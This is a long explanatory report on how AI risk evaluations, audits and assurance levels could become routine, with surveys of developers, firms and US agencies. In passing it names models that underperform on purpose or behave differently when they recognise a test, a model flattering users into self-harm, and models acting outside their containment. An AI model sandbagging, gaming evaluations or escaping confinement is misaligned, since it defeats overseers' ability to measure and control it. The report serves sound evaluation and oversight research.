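# Making broad AI risk evaluations routine: the research, agreement and institutions required

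## What a broad AI risk evaluation is and how far the practice has spread

An AI risk evaluation is a structured attempt to find out what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is, and how well the system's safeguards would work. An evaluation is broad when it covers the full range of harm, from deliberate misuse to errors in daily use and effects on society. Companies that build large AI models run risk evaluations before releasing them. Government institutes and independent research groups run others, and some of the organisations that buy AI tools test those tools again where staff or customers will use them.

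As of December 2026, a few leading developers routinely evaluate their models. Elsewhere the practice is patchy, and much of it covers only one kind of risk. Closing that gap is a problem of change management, the planned move of many organisations from one way of working to another. This requires research to produce tests worth running, agreement on what counts as passing, and institutions to run the tests and act on the results.

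### Evaluation, audit and assurance

People in the field use "evaluation", "audit" and "assurance" loosely, which causes a good deal of confusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them separately. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. An audit is a narrower activity in which a qualified party systematically examines claims or practices and checks them against a stated standard. Assurance is the justified confidence that other people gain from this work that a claim is true when they cannot check it themselves.

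If a developer claims that its model refuses to help write malicious software, counting how often the model refuses is an evaluation. An audit would have outside specialists rerun the count, read the developer's internal records and compare its conduct with a written policy. A hospital or an insurer that reads the audit gains assurance. The amount of assurance depends on what the auditors saw for themselves and what they took on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, for reporting how much rests on each.

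Evaluations by a developer's own staff are called first-party, and those by an independent organisation are called third-party. The third parties include government bodies, mainly the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They also include non-profits such as METR, which reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its own models. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's systems.

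All of these focus on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI at or near the highest capability at the time. Deployers, the organisations that put a model to use, instead need to know whether it works safely on their own patients, job applicants or accounts. Brundage and colleagues exclude companies that only deploy AI from their auditing scheme. They add that an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if somebody had also audited the underlying model.

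### One evaluation from start to finish

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* is a useful public account of the method, written before the institute changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. The example here is invented, but its steps follow that account. Evaluators want to know whether a new model would help an inexperienced person attack a water company's computers.

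Evaluators begin by defining the harm precisely, a step called risk modelling. They ask who the attacker is, what that person can already do with a search engine, where such attacks usually fail, and whether the model could get the attacker past that point. AISI regards this work as the link between a test score and a statement about risk. Without it, evaluators may know that a model scored 60% on a test but not whether that score is cause for concern. The institute also aims to fix in advance which results would cross a capability threshold, a level of ability that should trigger action. This keeps evaluators from choosing a convenient threshold after they see the score.

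The evaluators then choose a test to stand in for the attack, since they cannot try it on a real water company. Automated question sets are cheap to run and cover many topics. In a "capture the flag" task, the model works as an agent, taking many steps with software tools to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer, and success is easy to score. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model freely. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. It comes closest to measuring how much the model would help an attacker, but it takes a long time and careful design. If the attacker in the risk model is a novice, the prompts should read like a novice's. AISI found that a model's performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area does not mean the model would score low in the others.

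A model that does badly on a test may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. Evaluators rewrite the prompts, adjust the settings that govern the model's output, train it further on similar tasks, get around its safeguards, and build scaffolding, which is software that lets the model use tools or query itself repeatedly. If they tune the model on the same tasks they later use for the test, the score will overstate its ability, so evaluators need to keep the two sets separate. AISI said it had a long way to go before it could claim to get the most out of a model that a motivated attacker might.

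Evaluators need a baseline to interpret the result. If novices complete two of ten steps with a search engine and five with the model, the model's contribution is three steps. How much that matters depends on the risk model. If the five remaining steps are the ones that stop real attackers, the finding is much less alarming than it looks. When answers are open-ended, a second AI model often grades them against an expert's marking scheme, and human experts check a sample of the grades. AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone and works in tiers. Automated testing takes one to two weeks, including the write-up. A surprising result leads to another one to two weeks of manual work, and a serious one leads to expert red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several more weeks.

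The developer then decides whether to release the model, restrict who may use it, add safeguards or hold it back, because the evaluator usually has no power to do so. Any new safeguards also need testing. There is some evidence that this step works even when nobody compels developers to act. Brundage and colleagues report that developers have fixed safety problems that AISI and CAISI found before release.

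Monitoring after release is the easiest step to drop. A developer may connect the model to web search, lengthen the documents it can read or let customers train it further, and each change can add abilities that the original test did not cover. The risk can also rise without any change to the model, for example when an outsider publishes a better agent framework or a new way around the model's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues judge that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want every conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds.

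### What "broad" adds

The water company case covers one harm and one type of attacker. A broad risk evaluation is a set of such exercises, and its breadth depends on which harms it covers. Brundage and colleagues sort the harms into four categories. They compare these categories with the safety policies of developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two US state laws (California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

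| Risk category | Examples | Company policies | California and New York laws | EU code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intentional misuse | Cyberattacks, weapons development, fraud, large-scale disinformation | Partly covered | Partly covered | Fully covered |
| Unintended behaviour | Deleting critical files, pursuing the wrong goal, escaping human control | Partly covered | Partly covered | Fully covered |
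| Information security | Theft of a model or of user data, sabotage of an AI system | Fully covered | Fully covered | Fully covered |
| Emergent social harm | Emotional dependence on a chatbot, encouragement of self-harm | Partly covered | Not covered | Partly covered |

The categories require different kinds of evaluation. Information security depends as much on a company's offices, hardware and staff as on its model, so evaluators can't assess it by prompting a chatbot. Emotional dependence develops over many conversations, so a one-hour test will miss it. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole organisations.

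To check that the list was complete, Brundage and colleagues reviewed the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. The four categories covered all of them except cases that did not involve frontier AI, such as self-driving cars, and cases without very significant harm. This is decent evidence about harms that have already happened and made the news, but weaker evidence about other harms, because the database leans towards English-language media and highly visible events, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes. They also deliberately leave out slow structural change, such as people losing skills that they hand over to AI, or upheaval across the economy. They therefore use "broad" to mean every harm traceable to something a company did or failed to do.

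### When evaluation counts as routine

An organisation evaluates AI routinely when five things are true. Evaluation happens by default. Qualified people do it. They follow a standard that others also use, so outsiders can compare results. A bad result can delay, change or stop the use of the system. The evaluators repeat the work when the system changes.

A company can test extensively and still not meet these criteria. It may use excellent private methods instead of a shared standard, or test thoroughly at launch and never again. Frontier developers, ordinary firms and public bodies each fail to meet a different criterion.

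### Frontier developers

Frontier developers come closest. The leading ones run internal evaluations, red teaming and tests of whether a model behaves as intended, so they do fairly well on the first condition.

Developers rarely report results on the same tests of safety, fairness and factual accuracy. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) compared what developers had published about seven well-known models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Nearly all the developers reported results on the same capability tests, such as mathematics and coding. For common tests of safety, fairness and factual accuracy, most cells in the table were empty, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two. Developers may have used private tests instead, but outsiders cannot use those to compare the models. Openness has also declined recently. The average score on the Foundation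 Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI companies disclose, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

Third-party evaluation was even more limited when Brundage and colleagues surveyed it in December 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Participation was voluntary and came mostly from a few developers. The White House accord of September 2026 has since added commitments, but these are also voluntary. Each assessment covered a system at one point in time, and companies frequently updated their systems without inviting the evaluators back, so outside evaluations were not regularly repeated either.

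Little had changed on standards or qualifications by the following autumn. Krywko wrote in a September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard yet existed for what a rigorous audit involves. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, which is a demanding test of whether a team is qualified. Consequences exist where a developer chooses to impose them on itself, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date.

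### Ordinary firms

Ordinary firms that use AI are a far larger and fast-growing group. In June 2026 about 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI, up from 12% in late 2023, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS). They most often adopted free software or bought a product, so the question for them is whether they test AI that other companies built.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) contains the survey figure that comes closest to measuring how far the practice has spread. Of the organisations that responded, 64% had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. That total consists of 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that do so once. Roughly a third had no process. But the question covered only security, one of four risk categories, and a secure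 tool can still give customers wrong or unfair answers. A cybersecurity survey also probably reaches organisations that take security more seriously than most.

Broader surveys measure policies and intentions more than testing. In a joint survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share whose companies had no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in a year. Average "maturity" was 2.3 on a four-point scale, where 2 means a company is still building good practices into its work and 3 means all the necessary ones are in place. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) gives the same average and appears to draw on the same survey, so the two publications should count as one piece of evidence. Respondents from its roughly 500 organisations were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment, so the sample presumably overrepresents firms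 that have such people. Even so, only about a third reached level 3 in strategy, governance or the control of AI agents, and for nearly every risk, fewer firms were acting on it than called it relevant. Organisations that had clearly assigned responsibility for this work averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those that had not. McKinsey sells advice on these matters, and its scale reflects its own view of good practice.

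Many firms rely instead on staff to check AI outputs. In DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, a UK government survey of 3,500 businesses in early 2025, 84% of those using AI said that staff gave its outputs at least some input or checking, and 67% said the checking was significant. This checking is useful, but it doesn't replace testing the system. Someone who reviews one job application at a time can catch a silly mistake but will probably never notice that the tool marks down a whole group of applicants. Firms also can't test tools they don't know their staff are using, and some use may escape their attention. In ONS data, 55% of British employees said they used AI for work or education, well above the share of businesses that reported any use, though the two figures measure different things.

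The best data on actual testing come from hospitals, because researchers asked them about it directly. Healthcare Dive reported US survey data from 2023 in which 65% of hospitals used predictive models, for example to flag patients at high risk. Of those, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias. Richer hospitals and those in larger health systems were more likely to run these tests. By 2024 the share using predictive AI had reached 71%, according to ASTP (2025), the technology policy office of the US health department. Most of those hospitals evaluated models for accuracy and bias and checked them again after introduction, but fewer did so for all or most of their models. Testing only some models falls well short of testing by default. These models also each do one job, which makes them easier to test than a general-purpose chatbot.

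### Public bodies

US federal agencies are the best-documented public bodies because they must publish lists of their AI uses. Their written rules for routine evaluation are also the most complete anywhere. A memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget required that, by 3 April 2026, every "high-impact" use have testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, trained staff and a way for people to appeal. An agency that could not comply had to stop using the system or obtain a waiver.

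In practice the lists are incomplete. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), by the think tank Brookings, found that the agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, 445 of them high-impact, and that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information on risk. Somebody may have run a test without recording it, so the figure may overstate the lack of testing by an unknown amount.

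For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for 90 deployed uses and withdrawn four others from operation, which is what a rule with consequences should produce. The Department of Energy relabelled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact, so the requirements no longer applied to them. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice, which use AI in law enforcement, had neither published an update nor answered the reporters.

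The weak point is relabelling, because the duty to test applies only to uses that the agency itself labels high-impact. The Trump administration narrowed the definition of that label from uses that "significantly influence" an outcome to those that form its "principal basis". Brookings traced 32 uses that agencies then downgraded, nine of them in law enforcement at the Justice Department. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category. The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses in the spring. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that by the autumn the agency's inspector general was calling for better classification of such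 uses.

Agencies are also slow to learn from one another. Officials at four agencies, including the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they were not prepared to share what they had learned from buying AI, such as which testing requirements to write into a contract. They said this was because no agency policy required them to collect those lessons.

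Developers have the skill to evaluate but no common rule, agencies have a rule but apply it unevenly, and most firms have neither. There are five competing views on what to fix first. One is that measurement must improve, because routine use of poor tests only spreads false confidence. Advocates of outside scrutiny would start with access and independent auditors, since companies have a strong incentive to judge their own work leniently. Others think the main fault is coverage, and want evaluators to study AI in real use and its effects on society as well as models in a laboratory. Supporters of legal duties blame incentives, because a developer competing with others will not keep paying for evaluations that its rivals skip. Defenders of voluntary evaluation answer that the methods are too new to write into law, and that customers, insurers and the fear of a bad reputation will spread good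 practice faster than a regulator could.

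## The view that measurement must improve first

If a law required every developer to run a set of safety tests before release, regulators, hospitals and insurers would soon treat a pass as evidence that a model is safe, whether or not the tests measured anything dangerous. People who want measurement to improve before such a law passes fear that it would lead these institutions to trust models they now have good reason to doubt.

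Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that nobody yet has a valid and reliable evaluation for many questions about safety in real use. In *The Evals Gap* (2024), Apollo Research draws on its experience testing frontier models and describes a gap between the evaluations needed to make rigorous statements about safety and those that exist. Neither group opposes legal duties, and Apollo Research welcomes governments' reliance on evaluations. Their evidence only partly supports the stronger claim that governments should wait for better measurement before making evaluations compulsory.

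### The case for waiting

The case for improving measurement first begins with the effort needed to build evaluations. Apollo Research estimates that running them is often only about a tenth of the total effort. The rest goes into building them, and one good suite can occupy a small research team for months. A duty to test would mainly lead to many more runs of existing tests. Apollo gathered from informal conversations with developers, government institutes and academics that these tests only spot-check each area of risk.

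In April 2025 OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to detect that a version of GPT-4o flattered users so heavily that it affirmed unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to illustrate a general bias: the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that the model can do. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the document. It repeats word for word the judgement in *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

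Developers will also have more reason to attack a test once its result can delay a product by months, and Apollo Research thinks some of these disputes could end up in court. A regulator whose case rested on a noisy score might well lose, and the loss could discredit sound evaluations too.

Making evaluations compulsory can also entrench a poor test. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper on general-purpose AI from the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) warn that rigid standards could do harm in a field this young. Test questions leak into training data, and models gain abilities that the standard's writers did not foresee. Paskov and colleagues propose a standing EU body of independent researchers to keep revising the standards, and do not conclude that the law should wait.

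### Three lessons from older fields

Weidinger and colleagues draw three lessons from how products such as drugs, cars and aircraft came to have tests that people trust.

Tests made products safer when they tracked real-world outcomes. Testing before release catches problems while they are cheap to fix, but some harms appear only in use. For example, reports to a US database of adverse events helped researchers link covid-19 vaccines to myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and health authorities then changed the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Yet by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with the system.

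Measures also need repeated correction. Early thermometers disagreed, and in trying to make them agree, scientists learned which liquids to use and more about temperature itself. Measures of misinformation need similar work. Weidinger and colleagues split misinformation into whether a statement is true, whether people believe it and how it spreads. Researchers can check truth from the model's output alone, but belief requires experiments with people, and spread requires studies of the wider systems that carry the statement. The tests should then be revised using what monitoring finds. If programmers keep misreading AI-written code that runs well, the next benchmark should score the code's readability.

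Finally, long experiments and shared tools need funding. Harvey Wiley, a US government chemist, could study the effects of suspect food chemicals on volunteers for years because an agency supported the work. Norms can also spread by simpler means. Model cards, which are standard documents that describe a model, include a space for results by demographic group, and Weidinger and colleagues credit them with making testing by group more common.

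Generative AI makes all three harder to apply. Unlike a drug, which has a stated use, a general-purpose model is designed without a fixed list of uses, so evaluators struggle to say what to measure. The same prompt can also produce different answers, and some risks, such as emotional dependence, take months to develop.

### Four properties of a good evaluation

Paskov and colleagues propose four properties that evaluations of general-purpose AI should have if institutions are to rely on them.

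A result has internal validity when it is true of the test itself and does not come from a flaw in the method. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, lacked internal validity when a researcher ran it ten times with the same style of prompt and got noisy results. A single run of such a test can put the worse of two models ahead by luck. Larger samples and statistical tests help establish internal validity, as does evidence that the questions were not in the training data.

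An evaluation has external validity if its result holds outside the test. Meta measured how often its Llama 3 model complied with harmful requests. But anyone could download the model and cheaply train its safeguards away, so the measurement described a version that a serious attacker had no need to use.

A result is reproducible if other people can get it again from the same data, code and conditions. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared its rankings of models with those from HELM, a large collection of benchmarks run by Stanford. On ten benchmarks the rankings agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.74. On four others the correlation was only 0.25, probably because HELM gave the models worked examples first and Desai and colleagues did not. Only three models appeared in both sets, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that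 a published score is hard to reproduce without the exact prompt.

A test is portable if different institutions can run it on their own equipment without much extra engineering. HELM is hard to port because it is expensive to run. According to Weidinger and colleagues, one run on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees and used 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, whereas a researcher could run older language benchmarks on a laptop within a few hours. Shared software such as AISI's Inspect reduces the engineering work but not the cost of computing.

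### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. Paskov and colleagues treat it as part of external validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a construct is a quantity nobody can measure directly, such as reasoning or bias, unlike a person's height. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers could not measure personality directly either.

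*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides construct validity into parts that researchers can check. Take a test of whether a chatbot makes users emotionally dependent. It has face validity if it looks like a test of dependence. It has content validity if it covers every important aspect of dependence, such as withdrawal from friends as well as hours of use. It has ecological validity if the conversations resemble real ones, and predictive validity if the scores forecast what later happens to users. Its scores should agree with those of other tests of dependence (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of something else, such as general fluency (discriminant validity). If doctors already have a trusted measure of dependence, the test has criterion validity if its scores agree with that measure. Of the 445 benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53% came with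 some evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Desai and colleagues checked the convergent and discriminant parts using the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two tests both measure bias, they should rank the models in a similar order. Tests of mathematical or factual ability mostly agreed with one another. Tests of bias, refusal and the ability to detect unsafe content often agreed weakly, and some pairs ranked the models in nearly unrelated or opposite orders. In one comparison, sharing an answer format predicted agreement between two tests about twice as strongly as sharing a subject.

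BBQ, a widely used bias test, shows how this happens. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Yet BBQ is often the only bias result that developers report for a new commercial model. If a law required only "a bias test", a developer could raise its score by improving the model's reasoning without reducing its bias.

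Well-made tests of bias may still agree only weakly because, as Desai and colleagues point out, bias may be several different things. Whether the tests are flawed or measure different things, a regulator who needs a single number for bias will struggle to get a reliable one. Comparing tests can also provide evidence that a test measures what it should. A benchmark for over-refusal, which means turning down harmless requests, agreed far better with other over-refusal tests than with any test of ability.

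### From a failed test to a safe model

In tests for dangerous abilities, a model's failure is the good result. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examines how a developer infers from this failure that the model is safe. In the water company example, the proxy task, which stands in for the attack, might be breaking into a practice computer. The full argument is then as follows.

1. Any model that could help carry out the attack could also complete the proxy task.
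2. The evaluators drew out the model's full ability, and it did not complete the proxy task.
3. Therefore the model could not help carry out the attack.
4. The evaluators repeated this for every serious way in which the model could cause harm.
5. Therefore the model is safe to release.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion depends on whether steps 1, 2 and 4 are true. Step 1 is easy to get backwards because ordinary exams are designed to show that people who pass can do the job. For the safety argument to work, a model that fails the test must be unable to do the dangerous task, which is much harder to establish. A model that is hopeless at breaking into computers might still write an email that tricks an engineer into giving away a password.

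Barnett and Thiergart find these assumptions easier to defend when the danger comes from people misusing a model than when it comes from a model acting on its own.

| Assumption | Misuse by people | A model acting on its own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators considered every serious route to harm | Perhaps defensible with expert help, but difficult where the attacker is a well-funded state | Much harder to defend, since a model may notice routes that people miss |
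| Failure on the proxy rules out success at the real task | Perhaps defensible if evaluators know the subject as well as attackers do | No clear way to defend it, since a model may work in ways that no human would |
| Evaluators drew out the model's full ability | Perhaps defensible if evaluators have more access than users, such as a version without safety training | No clear way to defend it, since a model may underperform on purpose |

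Developers also use evaluations to predict whether their next model will be dangerous, which requires further assumptions. Some milder ability has to appear before the dangerous one, and the gap between them has to be wide enough for evaluators to notice the warning and stop. Evaluators also have to track everything that makes models more capable, including better data and algorithms, and forecast accurately from it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can robustly justify the assumption about the gap, because no method exists for predicting its size or even whether there will be one.

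### What a clean test record proves

Apollo Research's *We need a Science of Evals* describes a mature field as one that can give statistical guarantees, for example that a bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000 under normal use.

Suppose the model fails each trial with probability p, and evaluators run n independent trials and see no failures. The chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were above the bound, evaluators would see no failures in n trials less than 5% of the time.

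A perfect score on 1,000 questions is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and one failure among them raises the upper bound to about 1.6 in 10,000. If people use the model a million times a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100 failures daily. Evaluators would need three million trials without a failure to show that the model fails no more than about once a day. The 100 daily failures would be a nuisance if they were rude replies, but could be a disaster if they were usable attack plans.

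Grading 30,000 answers would also take an expert 2,500 hours at five minutes each, which is more than a year of full-time work. An AI grader is much faster, but if it misses half of the failures, the true bound on the failure rate is twice as high.

The formula also assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use. Suppose that 1% of requests are in a dialect that the evaluators left out, and that the model fails on 1 in 50 of those requests. The overall failure rate is then at least 1 in 5,000, or 200 failures a day, but the evaluators would never see these failures, no matter how many trials they ran. Rewording the same questions doesn't help much. A test with 100 versions of each of 300 questions has 30,000 trials, but if the model always passes or fails all the versions of a question together, the test provides only as much evidence as 300 trials, and the bound is 1 in 100.

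Attackers search for a prompt that works rather than choosing prompts at random, and they can then reuse it. Casper and colleagues cite a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use. And if a model can recognise a test and behaves differently when it does, more trials won't reveal how it behaves outside tests.

### The research this view asks for

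People who hold this view want funders and developers to put far more money and staff into work of the following kinds:

- Defining what each test should measure, and comparing it with related tests before anyone relies on it. Desai and colleagues have published their data so that designers of new benchmarks can do this at fairly low cost.
- Measuring how hard evaluators tried. Apollo Research suggests reporting how much computing it took to bring out a behaviour, which would let a regulator tell a casual attempt from a determined one.
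- Inferring abilities that are rare or that a model suppresses, and designing tests that still work when a model recognises them.
- Sampling systematically from the ways people could use a model, and estimating how much of that range a test covers.
- Reporting statistical uncertainty, and running enough trials to detect the effects that matter.
- Comparing test results with what monitoring finds after release, then correcting the tests that predicted badly.
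- Forecasting the abilities of future models from tests on current ones.
- Setting practical thresholds for when an ability poses an unacceptable risk in a particular use.

Apollo Research believes that more resources, people and time could solve all the problems it describes. That seems too hopeful for elicitation if the goal is certainty. Testing alone can't prove that a technique invented next year won't bring out something new, so a forecast with stated odds is a more realistic aim.

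Governments that disagree about regulation could still share the results of this work. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that standardised evaluations could cut companies' costs across borders even if only some countries made them compulsory. Developers would also gain because, as *The Singapore Consensus* notes, more precise measurement reduces the need for large safety margins.

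### The objection from other industries

Other industries were regulated before their safety methods matured. The US Air Commerce Act dates from 1926, but by Apollo Research's own timeline, statistical analysis began to support aviation safety standards only after about 1960. Congress passed its main law on drugs in 1938 and its main law on car safety in 1966, long before today's drug trials and crash tests took shape. In the history that Weidinger and colleagues tell, public institutions helped to produce good measurement and did not have to wait for it, which supports the objection. Apollo Research also observes that while evaluation is mostly voluntary, few organisations have much reason to pay for evaluations or to build them. If so, a government that waits for the methods to mature may wait a very long time.

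Supporters of waiting can reply that aviation had faster and clearer feedback. When an approved aircraft crashed, the failure was obvious and investigators could examine the wreckage. If a model helps a fraudster, the evaluators who passed it may never find out. A commenter on Apollo Research's post pointed to another difference. Aircraft tests show that a plane can do something, such as fly a certain distance safely, while evaluators of dangerous AI abilities try to find the most a system could do under any circumstances. Nobody asks an aircraft maker to prove that a plane could never fly further than a given distance.

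The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to the risk. The dilemma is less severe than it looks, because a mandate can take different forms. The argument for waiting is strong against a law that permits a model's release once it passes a test, but weak against a duty to run tests and report the results. A crude test that finds a dangerous ability is still informative, because the model has shown that it can do the task, but a test that finds no such ability is reliable only if its methods are mature.

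Barnett and Thiergart reach a similar position. They think developers should probably run evaluations even when they can't justify the underlying assumptions, but should not then use the results to argue that a system is safe. They also want developers to publish each assumption and its justification for outside experts to review, and suggest that regulators could halt development when the justification is inadequate. Under that rule, poor measurement would delay a model's development rather than legislation. Apollo Research expects that people will soon make high-stakes decisions using whatever evaluations they have, which gives the matter some urgency.

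## The view that outside access and independent auditors must come first

People who put outside access first think the main obstacle is that developers choose which tests to run and which results to publish. Better tests would do little for a hospital or an insurer if that continued. Developers know more about their models than anyone else, but they lose money when a release is delayed. Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for giving independent auditors access to confidential information so they can check developers' work.

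The case for outside auditors holds even if everyone at the company is honest. A close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts, especially when it has spent a year on a model and has a launch date to meet. Outsiders don't have these problems. Auditors who work with several companies can also compare them and, when a safeguard works well at one, pass it on to the others.

Brundage and colleagues point to the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, in which Boeing certified too much of its own work and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns. Independent auditors have failed too, notably at Enron and Wirecard, whose accounts were fraudulent. Those failures are stronger evidence against the way companies choose and pay auditors than for letting companies check themselves.

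Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to do most of the auditing, under a public "auditor of auditors". Governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and they already have considerable power over AI through regulation and national security policy. But private auditors would start at a disadvantage because most expertise in frontier safety is still inside AI companies, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) notes.

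### Why publishing more would not be enough

Making developers publish everything that bears on safety would cost less than independent audits but wouldn't replace them. Some of that information would help criminals or reveal trade secrets, and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. Anthropic, itself a developer, gives the same reasons in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Developers also use some models only internally, where the public can't test them.

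A company that writes its own report decides what goes in it, even when the report is very long. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Asking the company doesn't always work either. In August 2026 a member of the US Congress asked Anthropic about several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs or said how often, in the past year, a model in internal use had acted outside the container meant to confine it. The letter gives one side of the exchange, and Anthropic may have had good security reasons to withhold the logs. But an auditor with access to them could have counted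 the cases and published the number.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators of dangerous abilities often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its member firms use third-party assessments "where appropriate" to complement their own. Both wordings leave companies a lot of room to decide how much an outsider needs to see.

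### The four AI Assurance Levels

At each higher AI Assurance Level (AAL), auditors check more for themselves. In the water company example, the developer might claim that its model gives novices little help with an attack and that the model's filters stop those who try.

At AAL-1, or limited assurance, auditors usually spend a few weeks on one system. They send prompts to several versions of the model, read its written reasoning and switch its filters on and off. They also interview a few key staff and read some internal documents about the system. They could report, for example, that three weeks of testing produced no sign that the model helps novices attack a water company. But they mostly accept the company's statements, including those about how it trained the model. They could fail to learn that the company has a more dangerous model or that its staff ignore its release policy. They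 could also miss an ability that takes skilled elicitation to bring out.

AAL-2, or moderate assurance, takes months. Auditors see some of the model's inner workings, remove all its safeguards, and read samples of the training logs along with records of past incidents and decisions. They rerun some of the company's tests and check that the model they examine is the one customers use. This lets them catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results. In the example, they could confirm that the company ran its attack tests as described and followed its release procedure.

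AAL-2 auditors still trust that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. Suppose a company has 200 versions of its models, five of which have serious problems, and the auditors examine 20 at random. They have about a 59% chance of missing all five. If the company picks the 20, it can leave out all five.

At AAL-3, or high assurance, auditors stay for years and may examine anything the company does. They have "white-box" access to every model, so they can inspect the numbers that determine its behaviour. They also see the training data and relevant internal messages, and they follow training runs and releases as they happen. With a full account of how the company used its computing power, they could say that it had not hidden a large training run. They still have to assume that their monitoring tools work and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.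 A company that tampered with the tools, or a supplier that tampered with the chips, might fool them.

At AAL-4, or very high assurance, auditors assume that the company has ample resources and will cheat if it can. Several independent teams inspect its buildings at short notice, take apart samples of hardware and use logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Insiders can earn a bounty for reporting undeclared computing. A company could then deceive the auditors only with a completely new trick or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's claims.

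Their estimates of cost, which they call very uncertain, and of readiness date from January 2026.

| Level | Length of audit | Rough cost | When auditors could do it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | At least several months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
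| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice because only some very recent assessments had reached it. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report was among the first. Some other professions would not count such limited work as an audit, but Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

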